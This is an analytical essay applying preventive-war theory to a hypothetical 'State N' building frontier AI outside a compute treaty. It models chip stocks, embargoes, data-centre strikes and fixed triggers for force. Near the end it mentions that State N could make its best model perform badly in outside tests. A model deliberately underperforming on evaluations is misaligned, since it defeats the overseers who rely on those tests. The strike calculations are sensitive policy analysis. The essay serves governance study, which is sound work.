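After some years of containing State N, members may have to decide whether to keep waiting or attack. Political scientists have modeled a similar choice in their work on preventive war to explain why waiting can be hard even when both sides want peace. To apply these models to State N, members would also need to estimate how much time each course would gain and how much damage it would risk.

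### The promise a rising state cannot make

War is so costly that there is usually some settlement both sides would prefer. Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), asked why rational governments sometimes fail to reach one. His two main reasons were that each side has a motive to misrepresent what it privately knows about its own strength and resolve, and that each may be unable to commit to keeping a bargain. A LessWrong essay, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, argues that both problems, especially the lack of commitment, add to the risk of war before anyone builds superintelligence.

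State N might promise never to use its future models against members if they let it keep building. It may be sincere now, but nothing would hold it to the promise once it was much stronger. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains that both sides know this, even though they would prefer such a guarantee to fighting.

A simple model shows when this leads to war. Let V be the value of whatever the two sides are disputing. Members would win a war today with probability w1, and a later one, against a stronger State N, with the lower probability w2. Let B be the most that State N can give them before it becomes stronger. Members do better by fighting now if

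(w1 − w2)V > B.

The cost of the war cancels out because it reduces what members could gain by fighting on either date. If V is 100 and their chance of winning would fall from 90% to 30%, they would lose 60 by waiting, so an offer of 40 is too small to prevent an attack. But if their chance fell in two equal steps and State N could offer 40 before each, members would lose only 30 at a time and have no reason to attack.

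Powell (2006) shows that a large, rapid shift in power is the common mechanism behind preventive wars, pre-emptive attacks and disputes over things that affect future bargaining power. State N's slow pace is therefore a reason for patience, provided members use the time to bargain.

State N's chips affect its future bargaining power, but unlike economic growth, they can be inspected or handed over, so members need not rely on State N's word. But State N would then have less to bargain with. It would need a promise that members would not return with further demands, and Libya's experience makes such a promise hard to believe. Small steps might help here too, with State N putting 1,000 chips at a time under inspection and members giving it access to a little more supervised computing power in return.

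Leventoğlu and Slantchev point out in *The Armed Peace* (2007) that the standard theory does not explain how fighting solves the commitment problem. Conquest might solve it, because a conquered state can no longer rise. But a strike on a data centre leaves the government and its ambitions in place, so members could face the same decision again once State N had rebuilt.

### Attacking on unclear evidence

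In *Known Unknowns* (2014), Debs and Monteiro assume that a state chooses whether to arm and that its rival may not see it happen, whereas in many older models power shifts by itself, as when one economy grows faster than another. If the rival sees everything, nobody fights, because the threat of attack deters the state from arming. If the state can hide its work, it may hope to finish before anyone notices. Its rival knows this, and may attack without conclusive evidence. In their model, the more effective preventive war is, the more likely governments are to use it against states that were not arming, which is an uncomfortable result for anyone designing better ways to attack. Debs and Monteiro illustrate their theory with the invasion of Iraq in 2003.

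Bas and Coe's *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016) models when one state attacks another to stop it from building a nuclear bomb. The second state works towards a bomb for years, while the first follows its progress through imperfect intelligence. The first state does better to wait as long as success seems far off, since the programme may fail without a war. It attacks when it believes success is near. It can overestimate the programme and fight a needless war, or underestimate it and let the other state get the bomb.

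Waiting until the last moment is especially risky with chips. Analysts who counted State N's chips correctly could still misjudge its progress by about five months if they assumed the wrong rate of algorithmic improvement. A government that planned to act three months before success could therefore be too late, and a strike would not remove a finished model that State N had already copied abroad. The nuclear record also supports acting earlier, because the strikes that delayed programmes came well before the target was close to a bomb.

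In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger is a long, ambiguous period before AGI, when governments cannot tell what their rivals can do. She thinks a faster and more open race might be more stable. Miles Brundage argues in the same volume that speed is itself the danger, because competitors cut corners on safety and security. Kreps's view seems to conflict with Powell's model, in which slow growth is reassuring. The two are compatible if it matters most whether others can see the growth. Members have time to negotiate if they can see deliveries arriving over six years, but if they hear only rumours in that time, they could have many occasions for a mistaken attack.

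### How much time each course buys

The table shows how many months pass before State N has enough chips to match today's 5×10^26 FLOP run in 180 days. State N starts with 5,000 chips, buys 1,000 a month unless members interfere, and loses none to breakdowns.

| What members do | Algorithms do not improve | Compute needed falls threefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 76 months | 15 months |
| Halve imports from the start | 153 months | 19 months |
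| Stop imports from the start | Never | 30 months |
| Destroy half the chips in month 12 | 85 months | 18 months |
| The same, but State N then triples its purchases | 36 months | 16 months |
| Destroy half the chips in month 60 | 109 months | Too late |
| The same, but State N then triples its purchases | 76 months | Too late |

If algorithms do not improve, State N needs 81,300 chips. By month 60 it has 65,000, and a strike that destroys half of them leaves 32,500. At its current rate of purchase, State N takes 32 months to replace what it lost. But if the attack leads its government to buy 3,000 chips a month, it reaches 81,300 in month 76, the same month as it would have without the strike. A strike in month 12, when State N has only 17,000 chips to lose, would bring that date forward by more than three years if it led State N to triple its purchases.

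Halving imports buys 76 months in the same column, more than twice as much as the later strike. Containment looks much less impressive once algorithms improve. With a threefold annual gain, the number of chips State N needs after t months is

81,300 × 3^(−t/12),

and its stock meets that falling requirement after 15 months, or 19 if members have halved its imports. The embargo buys four months. A strike in month 60 would come nearly four years too late.

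Strikes do better if State N cannot buy replacements. Suppose members stop all imports and destroy a fraction f of the chips, while the compute needed for a given result falls by a factor of r each year. The strike then adds

ln(1/(1 − f)) / ln r

years to whatever the embargo achieves alone. With a threefold annual gain, destroying half the chips buys about eight months and destroying 90% buys 25 months. If algorithms improve only 1.5-fold a year, the same strikes buy 21 months and nearly six years.

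Members would want to check the threefold rate because so much depends on it. It is close to the estimate in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., Epoch AI, 2024), which found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. Across that range, halving State N's imports gains between two and seven months.

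*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) gives a reason to expect slower progress. Much of the measured gain came from replacing an older design with the transformer, and the gain was larger for big models than for small ones. State N already has the transformer, so it cannot make that gain again. Both studies cover 2012 to 2023, not the three years since. Threefold seems a fair summary of that period, but it may be too high for a small country working alone under research restrictions. At 1.5-fold, halving imports would delay State N by nine or ten months.

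### A rule for the decision

Members can weigh these delays against the risk of war. Let p be the chance that State N's programme does harm D if nobody acts. Interdiction would prevent that harm with probability s1, and containment with probability s2. Interdiction also carries a chance e of a war that does harm W, and it causes members diplomatic harm K even if no war follows.

If members contain State N, they expect to lose p(1 − s2)D. If they interdict, they expect to lose p(1 − s1)D from the programme, plus eW + K. Interdiction is the better choice if

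p(s1 − s2)D > eW + K.

Suppose interdiction would work 60% of the time and containment 35%. The harm they aim to prevent is 100, interdiction has a 10% chance of starting a war that would do 40 in harm, and the diplomatic damage is 2. Members should then interdict if p is above 0.24. If the war would do 200 in harm, perhaps because State N has a nuclear-armed ally, p has to be above 0.88.

The rule assumes that containment carries no risk of war, but the oil embargo on Japan suggests that it carries some. Members could correct for this by counting in e only the risk that attacking adds to that of containment.

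The values of s1 and s2 are hard to estimate because most measures delay a programme without ending it. A delay prevents harm only if something removes the danger in the meantime, such as State N joining the treaty or researchers learning how to build such models safely. Suppose the chance of this is 10% each year, members are deciding in month 60, and algorithms do not improve. Containment leaves 16 months, so s2 is 13%. A strike on half the chips leaves 49 months, so s1 is 35%. With the other numbers unchanged, the threshold for p is 0.28.

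But a strike may also make State N less willing to join. If it reduces the yearly chance of a solution from 10% to 5%, s1 falls to 19%, and interdiction is no longer worthwhile even if harm is certain. The same is true if algorithms improve threefold a year and members strike in month 12 without stopping State N's purchases, because three extra months leave very little time for a solution.

Members also need a way to estimate p from intelligence reports. For example, they might put p at 5% before an agency reports that State N is preparing a dangerous run. If the agency makes such reports in 80% of cases where the danger is real and 10% of cases where it is not, the report raises p to about 30%, enough to justify interdiction in the 0.24 example. But in about seven in ten such cases, members would be attacking a programme that was never going to hurt anyone. The rule still favours interdiction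 because the harm from a dangerous run is so large compared with the losses from acting. A government should decide whether it accepts those mistakes before it uses the rule. The calculation also agrees with Debs and Monteiro's finding, since a more effective weapon raises s1 and so lowers the amount of evidence needed to justify interdiction.

### Where the disputants differ

People who disagree about interdiction often disagree about only one or two of these inputs. The table changes the 0.24 example to reflect some of their arguments, using illustrative numbers that none of them has proposed.

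| Change to the example | Threshold for p | Whose argument it resembles |
|---|---|---|
| The chance of war is 2% instead of 10% | 0.11 | Hendrycks and colleagues, on covert sabotage |
| Interdiction works 45% of the time instead of 60% | 0.60 | Wildeford and Delaney |
| The harm is 50 instead of 100 | 0.48 | Frelinger and Mueller, on resilience |
| A war costs 200 instead of 40 | 0.88 | Hartung, on bombing China |
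| The harm is 10,000 and a war costs 200 | 0.009 | MIRI, on extinction |

MIRI believes superintelligence could kill everyone, which makes D large enough to outweigh almost everything else. If D is 10,000, a strike that raised the chance of success by one percentage point would be worth a 10% risk of the larger war once p passed 0.22. s1 is therefore worth examining closely, because a strike that only postponed the disaster might not raise it. MIRI's draft still treats force as a last resort, and MIRI has judged that a world where countries rely on sabotage to slow one another down carries an unacceptable risk of catastrophe. It hopes that a coalition including both superpowers would make s2 high enough that members rarely needed to attack.

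Hendrycks and colleagues want a standing threat that deters rivals, so that nobody has to carry it out. A successful threat lowers p. In the original example, reducing p from 0.3 to 0.2 would save members who were relying on containment 6.5 units of expected harm, more than the 6 units expected from an attack. But the target has to believe the threat. If an attack on China would fail the rule when the time came, Chinese leaders can work that out and have little reason to fear it. A threat of covert sabotage is more believable. With a 2% chance of a war that does 200 units of harm, sabotage has a threshold of 0.24, the same as an attack on State N with a 10% chance of the smaller war.

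Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* similarly restates the case for MAIM as three claims that lead to two conclusions, then reviews the grounds for each claim.

Jacob Stokes's report for CNAS, which proposes rehearsing an intervention against a Chinese AGI programme, is mostly about preparation. At an online event on 3 September, Stokes said agencies including the Defense Department and the National Security Agency should start working out what intelligence would justify intervening. They would also have to decide which facilities to attack and with what weapons, and estimate how likely the strikes were to start a general war. The attacks he discusses include ones made before China has AGI. He also wants diplomatic channels with China, and suggests that the United States could steal the technology if China developed it first, though he doubts that American intelligence is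 well organised to do so.

Wilkins quotes Stokes as writing that data centres "can be bombed with conventional munitions". But Stokes also calls strikes the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war, according to the French article *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*. His report gives a reason to keep D modest as well, at least where the fear is Chinese dominance. A country with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth or military power at a reasonable cost, and it might fail.

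An exercise like this would help officials most with estimating s1 and e, which they might otherwise have to guess during a crisis. The RAND exercises by Predd and colleagues show that officials can rehearse such decisions, but Stokes's version would have to cover targets and intelligence in more detail. Hu Xijin's response shows the danger of rehearsing in public. If a rival learns that a government is rehearsing how to bomb it, that alone may raise e.

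Frelinger and Mueller would rather reduce the need for an attack. They base their AGI Rideout strategy on the danger of believing that the first country to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. The name recalls nuclear forces built to ride out an attack and still retaliate, so that leaders did not have to launch at the first warning. A resilient AI industry would similarly leave American leaders more choices, whichever country moved ahead. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* also favors resilience over threats of preventive war, and combines it with mutual restraint and assurance.

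Resilience lowers D most convincingly when the harm is a cyberattack or a military defeat. It would help much less against a superintelligence that nobody could control, so MIRI is unlikely to accept Rideout as a substitute for a treaty. State N's models would be years behind what members had built before the treaty, so resilience looks like a good first step against State N. Members could build it without knowing p, and it would still be useful if State N turned out to be harmless.

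The target can influence the inputs too. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller groups the ways to avert a preventive attack under three headings, and each works on a different part of the rule:

- Protecting data centres, by hardening, hiding or duplicating them, lowers s1.
- Threatening to retaliate raises the expected cost of war, although the threat is weak if the victim cannot tell who attacked.
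- Reassuring the other side, for example through transparency or shared technology, lowers its estimate of p.

State N would probably try all three, and they can work against one another. Moving chips into tunnels makes a strike less useful, but it also makes State N's claim to be running a civilian programme harder to believe. Members can partly influence which it chooses. If they promise not to use inspection reports as target lists, and keep that promise, reassuring them becomes less dangerous for State N than hiding its chips.

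### Fixed triggers and case-by-case judgment

Members could settle much of this in advance by agreeing on a trigger, a measurable condition that starts a particular response. When officials judge case by case, each delivery of 1,000 chips to State N looks too small to justify a crisis, so they can always put off the decision for another month. A trigger would make that delay harder. Publishing it would also let State N know what to avoid, and allies could argue about the threshold before any of them was frightened.

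Finke studied a related problem, the conditions for relaxing a compute treaty, and found a tension between accuracy and verifiability. A fixed date is easy to verify, but it may arrive while AI is still dangerous. A condition such as "researchers have made AI safe" is closer to what matters, but governments would argue about whether it had been met. Developers would also try to satisfy the wording of any condition rather than its purpose. None of the eight sets of arms-control and environmental agreements he surveyed specifies conditions for ending the whole treaty. Finke recommends a fixed period after which a new organisation would decide on more detailed conditions.

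The same difficulties affect a trigger for force. A chip count is fairly easy to verify, but it becomes a less accurate measure of capability as algorithms improve. Suppose members agree to act when State N has 16,300 chips, enough for a 180-day run of 10^26 FLOP. If algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, about 1,800 chips could do the same work two years later. Members would have to keep lowering the trigger, and at 1,800 chips it would apply to a data centre too small for satellites to pick out reliably. Analysts could also report that State N had crossed the line when it had not, for example if they overestimated a stock of 14,000 chips by a fifth.

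A trigger based on what models can do would avoid that drift. Stokes wants the United States to track performance thresholds for frontier systems as well as the inputs to AGI. But he warns that the phases of a race may blur together if nobody can clearly see AGI arrive. State N could keep its best model secret, or make it perform badly in any test outsiders could run.

Fixed triggers would make sense for measures that members can reverse, with the use of force left to judgment. At 10,000 chips, for instance, members might automatically stop all sales and offer supervised access. At 16,300 they might demand inspections, and the coalition's analysts would have to produce a joint estimate of p within a month. A refusal would lead to more sanctions and further talks, but would not authorise a strike. Before using force, members would still have to explain why they thought the attack would prevent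 the harm and how they would stop State N from replacing the chips. *AGI governance through multi sovereign deterrence* proposes a steeper escalation for AGI projects, in which states move from collective off-switches to unilateral intervention in extreme cases.

The MIRI draft also combines numerical limits with judgment, because crossing a training limit can create a presumption of guilt, but members must still decide whether force is necessary and proportionate. Each member decides this for itself, which is the draft's weak point. If five governments estimate p independently and the true figure is just below the threshold, the one with the highest estimate may attack while the other four still want to negotiate. Requiring a second government to agree before anyone used force would reduce that risk, but it would also slow the response to a former member with 100,000 chips. Members would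 therefore need to choose the second government, and agree on what evidence it would accept, before the former member's notice period ran out.
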